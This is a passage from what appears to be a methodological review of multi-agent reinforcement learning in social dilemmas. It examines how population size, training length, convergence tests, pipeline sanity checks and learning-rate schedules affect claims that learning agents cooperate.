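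The Tragedy of the Commons doesn't get steadily harder with more players. It requires three cooperators with either four or five players, so players choosing at random reach that number 31 per cent of the time in a group of four and 50 per cent in a group of five. Souly and colleagues point this out. Comparing scores at four and five players is therefore weak evidence of how well shaping scales.

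The researchers also varied how many players used SHAPER. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, group welfare was highest when about a third of the players did. Above that share, the SHAPER agents exploited the few remaining naive learners too heavily. In Snowdrift, where only one player needs to shovel, adding SHAPER agents kept improving group welfare. In the other two games, adding them did not help, although two SHAPER agents coordinated in a group of three.

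"About a third" is a rough figure in groups this small, since the nearest possible fractions with five players are one in five and two in five. Souly and colleagues suggest that shaping may perform poorly as groups grow without limit, but an experiment that stops at five players is only weak evidence for that.

### Thousands of players with one network

Parameter sharing means that adding players takes much less computation, because only one network has to learn. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed agents on a square grid, where each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours at every step. All agents used the same deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning. Its only inputs were the last moves of the agent and its neighbours.

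Weng and Lee were mainly interested in exploration, meaning how often agents try actions that currently look worse. They started training with a lot of randomness, gradually reduced it, and tested different amounts of early randomness. After 95,000 steps, they turned learning off and measured cooperation over another 5,000. More exploration during training led to less cooperation afterwards. At high levels of exploration, the network assigned nearly the same value to cooperating and defecting.

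To check whether this depended on population size, Weng and Lee repeated the experiment with the same payoffs and learning settings on grids of 30 by 30, 40 by 40 and 50 by 50, which hold 900, 1,600 and 2,500 agents. They averaged the results over 30 seeds. The three curves nearly overlapped. Agents on the larger grids cooperated slightly less when there was little exploration, which Weng and Lee attribute to more varied local conditions.

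The settings the researchers kept fixed could also be responsible. The network learns from a store of the 90,000 most recent experiences, and every agent adds one experience per step. With 900 agents, the store covers the last 100 steps, but with 2,500 it covers only the last 36. In another test, a larger store led to more cooperation when exploration was low, so a store that covers fewer steps might well reduce cooperation.

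The similar results across grid sizes are good evidence that the effect of exploration is not limited to small populations. They are much weaker evidence that cooperation scales, because a larger grid hardly changes an agent's situation. Each agent still meets its four neighbours at every step, so its incentives are not diluted and repeat meetings are just as frequent. This agrees with Geng and colleagues' condition for public goods games, which depends on group size, not population size.

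Every grid also had only one learner, a network shared by all the agents. In a separate experiment, Weng and Lee kept 900 agents but divided them at random into 10 groups, each with its own network, so about nine in ten of an agent's neighbours used a different network. Exploration had a less consistent effect on these agents, which Weng and Lee take as evidence that sharing one network causes the collapse. But the grouped agents also cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and Lee had to lower the cooperation rate that marked collapse from 0.55 to 0.15. Going from one learner to 10 therefore appears to have mattered far more than going from 900 agents to 2,500.

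### Agreement among 10,000 bargainers

Much earlier, de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2008) tested larger populations of simpler agents, from 10 to 10,000, in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 10 units, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A selfish responder should accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer should offer almost nothing.

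Each agent's strategy was a single number, which served both as its offer and as the lowest offer it would accept. A third of the agents always used 4.5. The rest were learners, half of which started near 4.5 and half near zero. They played randomly chosen neighbours in a scale-free network. The researchers allowed 3,000 games per agent at every population size and repeated each simulation 50 times.

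When the network was fixed, larger populations needed more games per agent to settle. This trend stopped at around 200 agents, mainly because the average was already close to the limit of 3,000 games. Outcomes were poor regardless of population size, with about 60 per cent of offers succeeding and the learners' average strategy at around 2.

In a second version, an agent could drop a neighbour that made low offers and link to one of that neighbour's neighbours instead. Populations of every size then settled close to the target of 4.5 after about 500 games per agent. Generally, more than 80 per cent of offers succeeded, and the success rate rose with population size.

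De Jong and colleagues' measure of speed probably makes large populations seem to settle faster than they do. They counted a population as settled once its average strategy varied by no more than 0.001 from then on. An average over 10,000 agents fluctuates less than an average over 10, so a large population can meet this criterion while its members are still changing their strategies. The rise in successful offers doesn't depend on the criterion, so it is better evidence.

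Without fixed agents, the learners drifted to offering and accepting almost nothing, whether or not they could change partners. The experiment shows that a large population can learn a fair standard when a third of its members already follow it. This is easier than solving a social dilemma, because once the others offer and demand 4.5, an agent does best by doing the same.

### Teams of language models

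In one experiment with language models, cooperation spread more easily in larger groups. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, had two teams play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the members of each team discussed every move and then voted. They added "seed" agents, trained to argue for cooperation, to teams of 5, 10 and 15, with five runs in each of two scenarios. With one seed, teams of 5 cooperated in 36 per cent of rounds in one scenario and 80 per cent in the other, while teams of 10 and 15 cooperated in at least 98 per cent in both. Teams without a seed also cooperated more as they grew, from 32 and 38 per cent with 5 members to 52 and 60 per cent with 15, so the seed does not explain the whole trend. The game still had only two sides, and a larger team only meant that more agents heard the seed's argument. In the same study, 100 agents traded in pairs,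 so no agent could address everyone at once, and seeds had much less influence. Trades between ordinary agents succeeded about 35 per cent of the time without seeds and 38 per cent when seeds made up half the population.

### Results by population size

The level of cooperation fell mainly where each agent interacted with more agents as N grew, as in the COOPER and SHAPER experiments. It held up where agents kept a small number of partners, as on the grid and in the ultimatum-game network. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that the number of partners caused the difference. COOPER is the only experiment in the table with more than five agents that each train their own neural network on their own reward. The evidence on selfish neural learners in larger groups therefore comes from only six runs per size, which may have been measured before training finished.

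| Experiment | Number of agents | Held constant | Runs per setting | Effect of adding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COOPER in the donation game (Song and colleagues) | 10, 30, 60 | Meetings per pair in an episode, total steps | 6 | Weakened: cooperation fell from 0.73 to 0.34 |
| One SHAPER agent among naive learners (Souly and colleagues) | 3, 4, 5 | Learning methods, number of SHAPER agents | 5 | Weakened: smaller advantage over naive learning |
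| Ultimatum game, fixed partners (de Jong and colleagues) | 10 to 10,000 | Games allowed per agent, share of fixed agents | 50 | Weakened in speed; success rate held at about 60 per cent |
| Shared network on a grid (Weng and Lee) | 900, 1,600, 2,500 | Four neighbours, payoffs, learning settings | 30 | Held, with slightly less cooperation at low exploration |
| Ultimatum game, changeable partners (de Jong and colleagues) | 10 to 10,000 | Games allowed per agent, share of fixed agents | 50 | Held in speed; success rate strengthened |
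| Language-model teams with one seed (Hsing and colleagues) | 5, 10, 15 per team | Number of seeds, number of teams | 5 | Strengthened: at least 98 per cent cooperation in teams of 10 and 15 |

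## What changes with longer training, and when has training converged?

Whether a study finds cooperation can depend on when training stops. Early in training, agents can look cooperative because they have not yet learned to exploit one another, or selfish because cooperation takes a long time to spread. To call a result converged, a researcher has to show that it stays the same with further training and that no agent can gain much by retraining while the others stay fixed.

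### Three verdicts from one experiment

Perolat and colleagues trained a group of independent learners, each on its own reward, in Harvest, where apples regrow faster when more of them remain. The group went through three phases.

| Phase | Episodes (1,000 steps each) | Apples the group collected | Apples left on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naivety | 1 to about 900 | Close to the highest level of the whole run | Plenty throughout each episode |
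| Tragedy | About 900 to 1,500 | Fell to less than half the starting level | None by about halfway through an episode |
| Maturity | From about 1,500 | Recovered to slightly above the starting level | Some until the end of the episode |

A researcher who stopped training at episode 500 would have reported that selfish agents manage a shared resource well. One who stopped at episode 1,500 would have reported a tragedy of the commons, and one who stopped at episode 3,900 would have reported a recovery.

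The agents in the first phase left apples unpicked because they lacked skill, not because they were showing restraint. They moved at random at first and picked apples only when they came across them, so plenty remained to regrow. Once they learned to head for the densest patches, they harvested faster than the apples could regrow.

A simplified model shows how skill can first help and then hurt. Suppose that n active agents each harvest a fraction q of the remaining apples per unit of time, so that q measures skill, and that a stock of S apples regrows at the rate S(1 − S/100). The stock settles where harvest equals regrowth, at S = 100(1 − nq), and the group's harvest is then:

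H = 100 · nq · (1 − nq)

In an invented example, an unskilled group with nq = 0.4 collects 24 apples per unit of time. When the agents improve until nq = 0.9, they collect only 9. If they then keep half the group out of play, nq falls to 0.45 and the harvest rises to almost 25. These changes follow the same order as the three phases. In the experiments, the recovery did depend on agents removing one another from the game with the beam, as groups that trained without it learned much less sustainable policies.

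Two checks help tell restraint from lack of skill. One is to compare the trained group with agents that act at random, since a group that leaves no more apples than they do has not shown restraint. The other is to train an agent alone. When Perolat and colleagues did this on a small map, the agent learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples, so an agent trained this way could learn to conserve them when no others were there to take what it left.

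The incentives also changed during training. After 500 episodes, each additional agent that went without the beam lowered the others' returns. After 3,000 episodes, an agent got a higher return by using the beam whatever the others did, although the average return would have been highest if seven agents had refrained. Whether refraining counts as cooperation in this game therefore depends on when in training the researcher measures the incentives.

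Perolat and colleagues say the last phase continues indefinitely, but no finite run can establish that. Longer training also does not always remove an advantage that an agent gained early by luck. On maps with walled areas, the first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time, and on one of these maps the others never caught up.

### Behaviour that a small network or batch cannot learn

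A network can also be too small to learn the more difficult of two behaviours. Leibo and colleagues found that larger networks led to more defection in Gathering but more cooperation in Wolfpack, and they explain the difference by which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, attacking a rival is harder because it means aiming a beam at a moving target, while collecting apples peacefully hardly depends on what the rival does. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because it takes coordination.

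Leibo and colleagues found that a larger store of past experience reduced defection in both games, and they offer a similar explanation. They suggest that the extra experience helped agents in Gathering more with dodging the beam than with aiming it, and gave agents in Wolfpack more opportunity to learn joint hunting. Weng and Lee later found an effect in the same direction with a shared network when exploration was low. But Leibo and colleagues compared only two network sizes, and their default network was tiny by current standards, so their results do not show what much larger networks would learn.

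Training length mattered less in Gathering than in Harvest. Differences in how often agents fired the beam appeared early and mostly lasted. When further training changed the firing rate, it almost always increased it, so a short run of Gathering is more likely to understate conflict than to overstate it.

New behaviour can also appear after a very long pause. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019) trained teams of one to three hiders against teams of one to three seekers. Each team shared a reward, so the experiment studies teamwork and competition, not a social dilemma. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and about 10 million episodes later the hiders learned to lock the ramps away.

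After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes. The researchers had expected the previous stage to be the last. The new stage took more than twice as long to appear as all the training up to the previous one, so someone who had doubled the length of the run as a check would have missed it.

Batch size affected whether agents reached the stage of locking the ramps. With the default batch of 64,000 short sequences, they needed about 132 million episodes. Halving the batch hardly changed that number, but with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 the agents never reached that stage. A behaviour may therefore fail to appear in a small experiment because the batch is too small.

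### Late cooperation and reversed rankings

All three of these experiments date from 2017 to 2019. In a model from 2026, defection came first and cooperation much later. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, where each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0. A lone defector gets 1 + b, and the cooperator it exploits gets −b. An agent's reputation lies between 0 and 1, and it rises when the agent cooperates and falls when it defects. Agent i learns from this reward:

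F_i = (1 − R_i) · (its own payoff) + R_i · (its neighbours' average payoff)

Here R_i is the average reputation of agent i's neighbours. These agents have altered rewards that give more weight to others when their neighbours have been cooperating.

The researchers estimate that an agent gains by cooperating once R_i exceeds 4b/(1 + 5b). At b = 0.3 this threshold is 0.48, just below the average starting reputation of 0.5, and cooperation spread early. At b = 0.47 it is 0.56, so most neighbourhoods start below it.

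For values of b near the point where cooperation breaks down, about half of all moves were cooperative for about the first 10,000 steps. Cooperation then dropped to almost nothing, and surviving clusters of cooperators began to grow only after about 100,000 steps. At b = 0.47, some runs ended with about 80 per cent cooperation and others with complete defection, although they differed only in their random starting conditions. The researchers followed cluster growth in one cooperative run for 150 million steps.

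A run of 50,000 steps could therefore have shown near-total defection whether or not its agents would later have learned to cooperate. Weng and Lee turned learning off after 95,000 steps on a similar grid, so their experiment would be worth repeating with longer training, even though their agents had no reputations and shared a network.

In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026), longer training confirmed one conclusion and reversed another. On a ring of 64 patches, 448 cooperators produce a resource that they and 192 defectors consume. Crowding lowers everyone's payoff. The agents cannot change roles and learn only whether to stay, move left or move right, so the study tests how learning affects the group's welfare, not whether agents learn to cooperate.

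| Who learns | Welfare after 200 episodes | Average welfare, episodes 1,400 to 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random movement) | 2,199 | No training |
| Cooperators only | 1,759 | 1,731 |
| Both types, at the same rate | 1,977 | 1,587 |

After 200 episodes, groups in which both types learned were better off than groups in which only cooperators learned, but by the end of the longer runs they were worse off. Their members had kept clustering more tightly, and the crowding penalty rises with the square of the number of agents on a patch. If two patches hold 10 agents each, the squares add up to 200, but moving 5 agents from one patch to the other raises the sum to 250.

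Welfare in both kinds of group stayed below that of random movement at every checkpoint from episode 20 to episode 1,600. The evidence that learning made these groups worse off is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which kind did better, although the long runs used only three seeds for each kind.

### Noise that changes where learning ends

Agents learn from random samples of experience, and this randomness can affect what they learn as well as how fast they learn it. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) conclude in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* that such noise helps agents learn to cooperate. Geng and colleagues similarly found that smaller, noisier batches helped agents escape defection.

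In Q-learning, the learning rate α controls part of the noise. If an action's rewards vary independently with variance σ², the agent's estimate of its value never settles completely. It keeps fluctuating with variance:

α/(2 − α) · σ²

At a learning rate of α = 0.1, the typical error is 23 per cent of the typical variation in a single reward, and at α = 0.01 it is 7 per cent. If defection is only slightly better for an agent, this error will sometimes lead it to rank cooperation higher and cooperate for a while. If its partner cooperates in response, both may continue to do so. However, more noise does not always favour cooperation. In the reputation model, raising the learning rate turned cooperation into defection, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute to new experience overwriting old.

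Noise also makes it harder to tell whether a result is final. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) reports transient cooperation, metastability and oscillations in Q-learning. A metastable state lasts long enough to look permanent, until something such as a rare fluctuation ends it. If the chance of this happening were 1 in 100,000 at each step, a run of 10,000 steps would have about a 10 per cent chance of including the change, and it would take about 300,000 steps to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

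### Why a flat return curve is not enough

Policies can keep changing while returns stay the same. In rock-paper-scissors, two learners can keep adapting to each other's choices forever, but their combined score is always zero. Zhang and Zhao found a comparable pattern when cooperators learned four times as fast as defectors. The agents formed bands that travelled around the ring, and under one pair of learning rates the bands appeared, disappeared and changed direction during further training.

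Policies can also drift towards a collapse of cooperation while returns stay the same. Suppose two agents always cooperate after the partner cooperates, and cooperate with probability q after the partner defects. As long as neither defects, q has no effect on their returns. In a neural network, q can still drift because updates for other situations change the same weights. If cooperating lowers an agent's own return by half as much as it raises its partner's, each agent has a reason to cooperate only while its partner's q is below 0.5. If q drifts from 0.2 to 0.6 in both agents, they still earn the full return from mutual cooperation, but either could now earn more by defecting.

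Researchers can detect such drift by comparing how policies saved at different points in training respond to a fixed set of test situations, including some that rarely occur in play.

### Tests of convergence

The simplest test is to train several times longer. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, did this with pairs of independent PPO agents in a Stag Hunt on a 5 by 5 grid. Each agent received 25 points for catching the stag together, received 2 for a plant, and lost 1 for meeting the stag alone. In three of the eight versions, all with a stag that moved at random, the agents ended up collecting plants and earned about 4 points between them, instead of the 50 they could have earned by catching the stag together. Training for 12,000 iterations instead of 1,000, along with a search for better settings, did not improve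 the result.

No fixed multiple of the original training length is safe for every game. A twelvefold extension is generous, but in hide-and-seek the last new strategies took more than three times as long to appear as the stage that looked final, and in the reputation model cooperation began to recover only after about ten times the length of the initial phase. If the learning rate or exploration depends on the planned length of the run, the researcher also has to state how the extension changes that schedule.

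Freezing the policies lets researchers test what agents have learned without further learning affecting the results. Researchers should also switch off exploration. With eight possible actions, as in Gathering, an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time fires its beam in 1.25 per cent of steps even if it has learned never to fire. However, some policies are random by design. An agent that forgives half of all defections would forgive all or none of them if it had to take its most probable action every time. In their long runs, Zhang and Zhao froze the agents every 20 episodes and tested them from a new starting arrangement with 1 per cent exploration, which is how they found the reversed ranking.

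A frozen policy may still be one that an agent would abandon if it kept learning. To find out, researchers can retrain one agent while all the others stay frozen, and measure how much it gains:

gain_i = (best return agent i can learn against the frozen others) − (its current return)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual unconditional cooperation fails this test because a retrained agent can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. Mutual tit-for-tat passes in a long game because steady cooperation is already the best reply.

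A small gain is convincing only if the retraining works, because an agent that learns badly will miss an improvement that exists. Researchers can check this by replacing a frozen policy with one that is easy to exploit and seeing whether the retrained agent exploits it. They should also repeat the retraining both from the agent's current policy and from scratch. The test still covers only changes by one agent. In the *SocialJax* version of Clean Up, a group in which nobody cleans can pass the test, although its members would earn more if three of them started cleaning together.

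Yasir and colleagues swapped policies between agents, a check that takes less compute than retraining but is weaker. In one version of their game, a hunter with a hunting partner earned 15.29 points, and a forager in its place earned 2.02. With a foraging partner, a forager earned 1.98 and a hunter 0.49. Neither type gains by switching to the other, but only retraining could show whether some third policy might do better than both.

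To test whether an outcome survives disruption, a researcher might replace a tenth of the agents with defectors or newly initialised learners, resume training, and see whether the group returns to its earlier behaviour. The disruption should create situations that the agents have rarely met. In the reputation model, agents in defecting populations rarely had several cooperative neighbours, so their estimates for those situations were still close to their random starting values. Adding a cluster of cooperators would show whether defection lasts once agents gain that experience.

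Unfamiliar partners can change the outcome even when no agent is learning. Zhang and Zhao took cooperators that had trained among randomly moving defectors and paired them with defectors that had learned where to move. Welfare fell from 1,759 to 883.

The remaining test is to start training from cooperative policies as well as selfish ones. If both starts lead to the same outcome, that outcome is much more likely to be the only stable one. In the Stag Hunt, they led to different outcomes. Yasir and colleagues trained agents for 500 iterations in a version where plants were worth nothing, which taught them to hunt, and then for 500 iterations in the original game. These agents earned far more than the foragers. The earlier twelvefold extension of training therefore showed that foraging was stable, but not that the game inevitably led to it.

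However, the hunters trained in the original game for only 500 iterations, compared with 12,000 for the foragers. Training the hunters for as long would show whether their cooperation also lasts.

### An explicit stopping rule

Some research on pricing algorithms trains them until they converge rather than for a fixed time. Sellers who collude to keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense, since each could gain by undercutting the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market, with 1,000 sessions for each group of settings. Each session continued until the algorithms met a definition of convergence, which typically took hundreds of thousands of repetitions.

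Such a rule must specify what has to stay the same and for how long. It might end a session once each agent's preferred action in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 steps, with a maximum length for sessions that never settle. Reports should include the sessions that reach this maximum, since leaving them out would make learning look more stable than it is. If exploration fades over time, preferences may stop changing only because the agents no longer try other actions.

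Calvano and colleagues point out that no theory guarantees that several Q-learners will converge, or that they will reach an equilibrium if they do, so they checked the strategies after learning had finished. In their sessions, the algorithms had learned the best response to their rivals or something close to it. When one undercut its rivals, they punished it for a limited time, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose, but remained substantial with three or four.

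High prices alone would have been poor evidence of collusion. In an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), algorithms restricted output, which raises prices, even when they had no memory of past moves and so could not punish anyone. They restricted it even more than algorithms with memory did. Calvano and colleagues suspect that these algorithms had failed to learn the best strategy. Their apparent cooperation, like that of the unskilled agents in Harvest, may have come from poor learning.

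Hundreds of thousands of repetitions may be too many for a real market. At one price change per minute, 500,000 repetitions take almost a year, and at one per day they take about 1,370 years. Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue. They chose algorithms that learn slowly by design, and note that prices began to rise long before learning was complete. But an early rise in prices does not establish collusion, because the algorithms may not yet have learned to punish a seller that undercuts them.

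## What can a short run verify?

A pipeline check, which runs about 1 per cent of the planned training steps, can show that the game, the learning code and the measurements work as intended, but not whether the agents will end up cooperating. In the default Clean Up setting of *SocialJax*, 1 per cent is 3 million of 300 million steps, or about 12 rounds of learning instead of 1,170.

### Checks on the game

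Scripted players can show whether a game is the intended dilemma before any agent learns. The researcher has some players always cooperate and others always defect, then compares their payoffs, for instance in a Schelling diagram. If a fine has the wrong sign or apples regrow too easily, mutual cooperation may yield no more than mutual defection. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026), a benchmark of 20 games in which partners both cooperate and compete, includes 101 fixed policies that contribute anything from nothing to everything. Pant and Yu also test whether an agent that halves its contribution gains at its partners' expense. Because no agent learns, the result depends only on the rules of the game.

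For its versions of Clean Up and Harvest, *OpenSocialJax* (2026) used language-model agents instead of scripts, and told them to care either about the whole group or only about their own score. This helps when a script is hard to write. But the agents told to be selfish could still clean, so an odd payoff could come from their choices as well as from the game's rules.

The next check is that the altered rewards have the same total as the points scored in the game. Reward exchange only moves reward between agents, so any other total means that the code creates or destroys reward. With seven agents and s = 0.25, the rewards for one apple must add up to 0.25 + 6 × 0.125 = 1 point.

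The logged return needs the same check. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) lists a fault in the training library RLlib that logged one agent's return instead of the sum. For seven agents with equal returns, the logged value would be a seventh of the true group return.

A healthy learning curve does not rule out such faults. Gou and Lu deliberately corrupted the data passing between the learning program and four simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. When up to a tenth of the values were wrong, checking that the curve improved by a minimum amount caught at most one faulty run in ten. Comparing the program's records with the task's, step by step, caught every fault wherever they tried it. Most of the policies still performed about as well as those from fault-free runs, so the main damage was to the record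 of the experiment. When every reward was replaced by zero, the log showed a return of 0, the best possible score in two of the tasks, although the policies were poor. These were single-agent tasks, but claims about cooperation also depend on logged returns.

Running the same seed twice should give identical trajectories. If it doesn't, something other than the seed affects the run, and nobody can replay a surprising result to examine it. The two runs should use the same machine, because Gou and Lu found tiny numerical differences between machines from the first step.

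Two methods can also face different games under the same seed. Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, found this in their own benchmark, where learning programs assign electric cars to charging stations. A single random generator controlled both the station failures and the agents' random choices. One learning method drew up to 64 random numbers per step and a random baseline drew one, so the stations failed at different times. In Harvest, the same mistake would make apples regrow differently for each method. Using separate generators for the game and the agents prevents this.

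### Checks on the learners

After one round of learning, the weights of every network should have changed, and none should be NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). If the code updates only the first of seven networks, the other six agents keep acting at random. In Harvest, this could leave plenty of apples on the map, which someone might mistake for restraint, as with the unskilled agents in Perolat and colleagues' work. *SLM Lab* (2019), a software framework for reinforcement learning, recommends logging the networks' outputs and checking that they change.

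An agent's weights can change without the agent learning the right thing, so the researcher should also train one learner against a fixed partner whose best reply is known. In a long Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, the best reply to unconditional cooperation is to defect. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate, provided the discount factor is above one third. A learner that defects against both may be ignoring future rewards, perhaps because the code treats every round as the end of a game. A learner that cooperates with both hasn't learned that it can earn more by exploiting an unconditional cooperator, so cooperation between two such learners would not show that they would keep cooperating once they had learned this.

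The fixed partner should be simple. Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, trained new prey against fixed predators in a grid game. On the larger of the two grids, the prey were still improving after 100,000 episodes, so the test was inconclusive.

Agents in a control group with a common reward have no temptation to defect, so the group should start to improve. If it never does, something other than temptation is preventing cooperation, perhaps poor exploration or a limit on what the agents can observe. A flat curve in a short run is ambiguous because the group may only need more time.

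### Checks on the comparison and its cost

Switching off the studied mechanism should change nothing else. For inequity aversion, setting α and β to zero should give the same trajectory and final weights as code without the penalties, run from the same seed. A comparison in Moumni and colleagues' benchmark would have failed this test. A revised reward function limited rewards to between −2 and 1, but the code also applied that limit in the runs meant to use the old function, so the comparison measured only part of the revision.

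Finally, the measured speed gives the cost of the full study:

total time = (steps per run ÷ steps per second) × number of runs

At 3,000 steps per second, a run of 300 million steps takes 28 hours, and 60 such runs take almost 70 days on one machine. The speed used in this estimate has to be measured with learning included. Guo and colleagues measured about 500,000 steps per second in Harvest with 1,024 parallel games, and at that speed 300 million steps would take 10 minutes, but their test used random actions and trained no network.

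Even a timed training run can give a misleading estimate of the full run's speed if it is very short. One of Pant and Yu's pairings of algorithm and game ran at 2 to 3 steps per second in the main study, so a million steps would take around 90 hours. The same pairing had finished a 500-step test within a two-minute limit, so it must have run at over 4 steps per second then. The full runs may have done more learning per step or shared a machine with other runs.

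### What 351 passes show

That 500-step test was part of a check of all 360 pairings of 18 algorithms with the 20 games in Coopetition-Gym. Each test ran for 0.05 per cent of the million steps planned for the main study, and the check took less than 15 minutes. In total, 351 pairings passed. Pant and Yu excluded the other nine because one algorithm represents an agent's partners by their average, which makes no sense in a game with only one partner.

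A pairing passed if it completed its 500 steps without a software error, whatever the agents did. One of the 18 algorithms acts at random, and it passed in all 20 games. Someone who downloads the benchmark can therefore expect every permitted pairing to start, but the result is not evidence that any agent learned to cooperate or learned anything else.

An algorithm can pass a short test even when its learning is broken. Three related algorithms passed on a six-agent game modelled on the Apache web server project. In a separate experiment on the same game, all 135 runs of these algorithms produced NaN (not-a-number) values at step 120. NaN values do not necessarily stop a program, so a test that checks only for errors can miss them. Pant and Yu also calculate the fraction of each run's logged returns that are valid numbers, and a short test could require that fraction to be 1.

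### Does the task require cooperation?

A common-reward group can also improve without any cooperation if its members can succeed separately. Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Certifying cooperation*, test for this before training. In their grid game, every agent must reach an exit, and each laser beam kills any agent of a different colour. An agent of the same colour can block the beam for the others. The agents share a reward, so these are team tasks, not social dilemmas.

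For each layout, a solver searches for a complete solution in which some agent shields another, and for one in which no agent does. The layout requires cooperation if solutions exist and all of them involve shielding. This check covers only solutions up to a set length, such as 25 steps on a 5 by 5 grid. Among 100,000 random 9 by 9 layouts with three agents and two lasers, about 98 per cent had a solution but only 8 per cent required cooperation. A solvable layout picked at random will therefore usually be one that agents can complete without helping each other.

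Molinghen and colleagues then trained five algorithms on pairs of agents. After training on 500 layouts, both agents reached an exit in 70 per cent of test episodes when they could manage without help, but in only 0.1 per cent when they needed it. With one algorithm, 44 per cent of agents still got out of the layouts that required help, almost always because one agent left and the other stayed behind. Counting individual exits would therefore have overstated progress towards cooperation.

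The control group therefore needs a measure that agents can't raise without cooperating. In the *SocialJax* version of Clean Up, the river stays clean for the first 50 steps, so apples collected early in an episode aren't evidence of cleaning. The control group's return has to exceed the return of a scripted group in which nobody cleans.

### Why early curves do not predict the outcome

The level of cooperation early in training can overstate or understate the later level, and further training does not always improve a policy. In *DynamAuction* (2026), a single bidding agent trained with PPO scored 3.59 on test auctions after 5 million steps and 2.61 after 50 million. Test scores also fell in the other two runs.

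An effect can also change sign between a short run and a long one. In the simplified harvest model from the discussion of longer training, halving effort raised a skilled group's harvest from 9 apples to almost 25 but lowered an unskilled group's from 24 to 16. A short run, in which the agents are still unskilled, would therefore make a mechanism look harmful even if it would save the commons once they became skilled.

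Rankings from a short run are no more reliable. In Zhang and Zhao's study, the ranking of two kinds of learning group reversed. In research on tuning other kinds of machine learning, *PriorBand* (2023) compared the rankings of 25 settings early in training with their final rankings. The rank correlation at 10 per cent of the budget was 0.8 or more on some benchmarks and lower on others. A researcher cannot tell from the first 10 per cent of training whether the correlation is high or low on a given benchmark. For simulated characters that learn to move, *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for Physics-based Character Animation* (2021) found that some of the better body designs did worse early in training.

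An early ranking can also last for a reason unrelated to cooperation. Molinghen and colleagues compared layouts that required five different patterns of help. The layouts' exit rates ranked in the same order before and after training, but the ranking mostly reflected how often individual agents got out, and the group as a whole hardly ever succeeded.

### A shortened schedule is a different experiment

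Many training programs lower the learning rate during a run, for example in a straight line to zero:

α(t) = α₀ · (1 − t/T)

Here α₀ is the starting rate and T is the planned number of steps. Changing T from 300 million to 3 million compresses the schedule. After 3 million steps, the learning rate is zero in the compressed run but still 99 per cent of its starting value in the full one. Summed over those steps, the learning rate in the compressed run is only about half that in the full run. The compressed run's curve flattens because the agents can no longer change, which is easy to mistake for convergence.

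*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) says that the planned end of training also affects the learning rate at every step under cosine decay, a common schedule that follows a curve instead of a straight line. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) notes that resuming after a cosine schedule has ended gives worse results than planning the longer run from the start.

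Keeping the full schedule and stopping early is better than shortening the schedule. *LoGRA* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to language models, stopped the runs of its largest models after 200 of 300 planned updates, without shortening the schedule for how much each update could change the model. However, a run that stops after 1 per cent may cover only the opening phase of a schedule. The agents in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) train with a learning rate that rises over the first tenth of the run. If it rises steadily, it has reached only a tenth of its peak after 1 per cent. Jaques and colleagues phased in their influence reward over as many as 350 million steps, so a run of 3 million steps would include very little of that reward.

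A constant learning rate followed by a short final decay avoids much of this, because a short run without the decay is the first part of a long one. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that this schedule performed about as well as a well-tuned cosine schedule. The evidence comes from language models, which are not trained alongside other learning agents.

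Other settings can have the same effect as the learning rate. In Pant and Yu's main study, the three algorithms that produced NaN values on the Apache game mostly trained normally when each agent received only its own payoff. In the shorter experiment of 100,000 steps, they failed under that reward as well. Pant and Yu attribute the difference to the main study's longer period of data collection before learning began.

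### Small games studied exhaustively

A small experiment can still be informative if the agents explore nearly everything in it. Atif and colleagues tested this with two predators chasing two prey. They compared independent learners with central learners, which store a value for each combination of moves by the two members of a team. Both kinds of learner used tables and trained for 200,000 episodes on each grid.

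| | 5 by 5 grid | 8 by 8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Possible arrangements of the four agents | About 280,000 | About 11.3 million |
| Share that the predators visited | 92 to 99% | 40 to 58% |
| Effect of the tie-breaking rule on capture time | At most 2 steps | Enough to change which method won |

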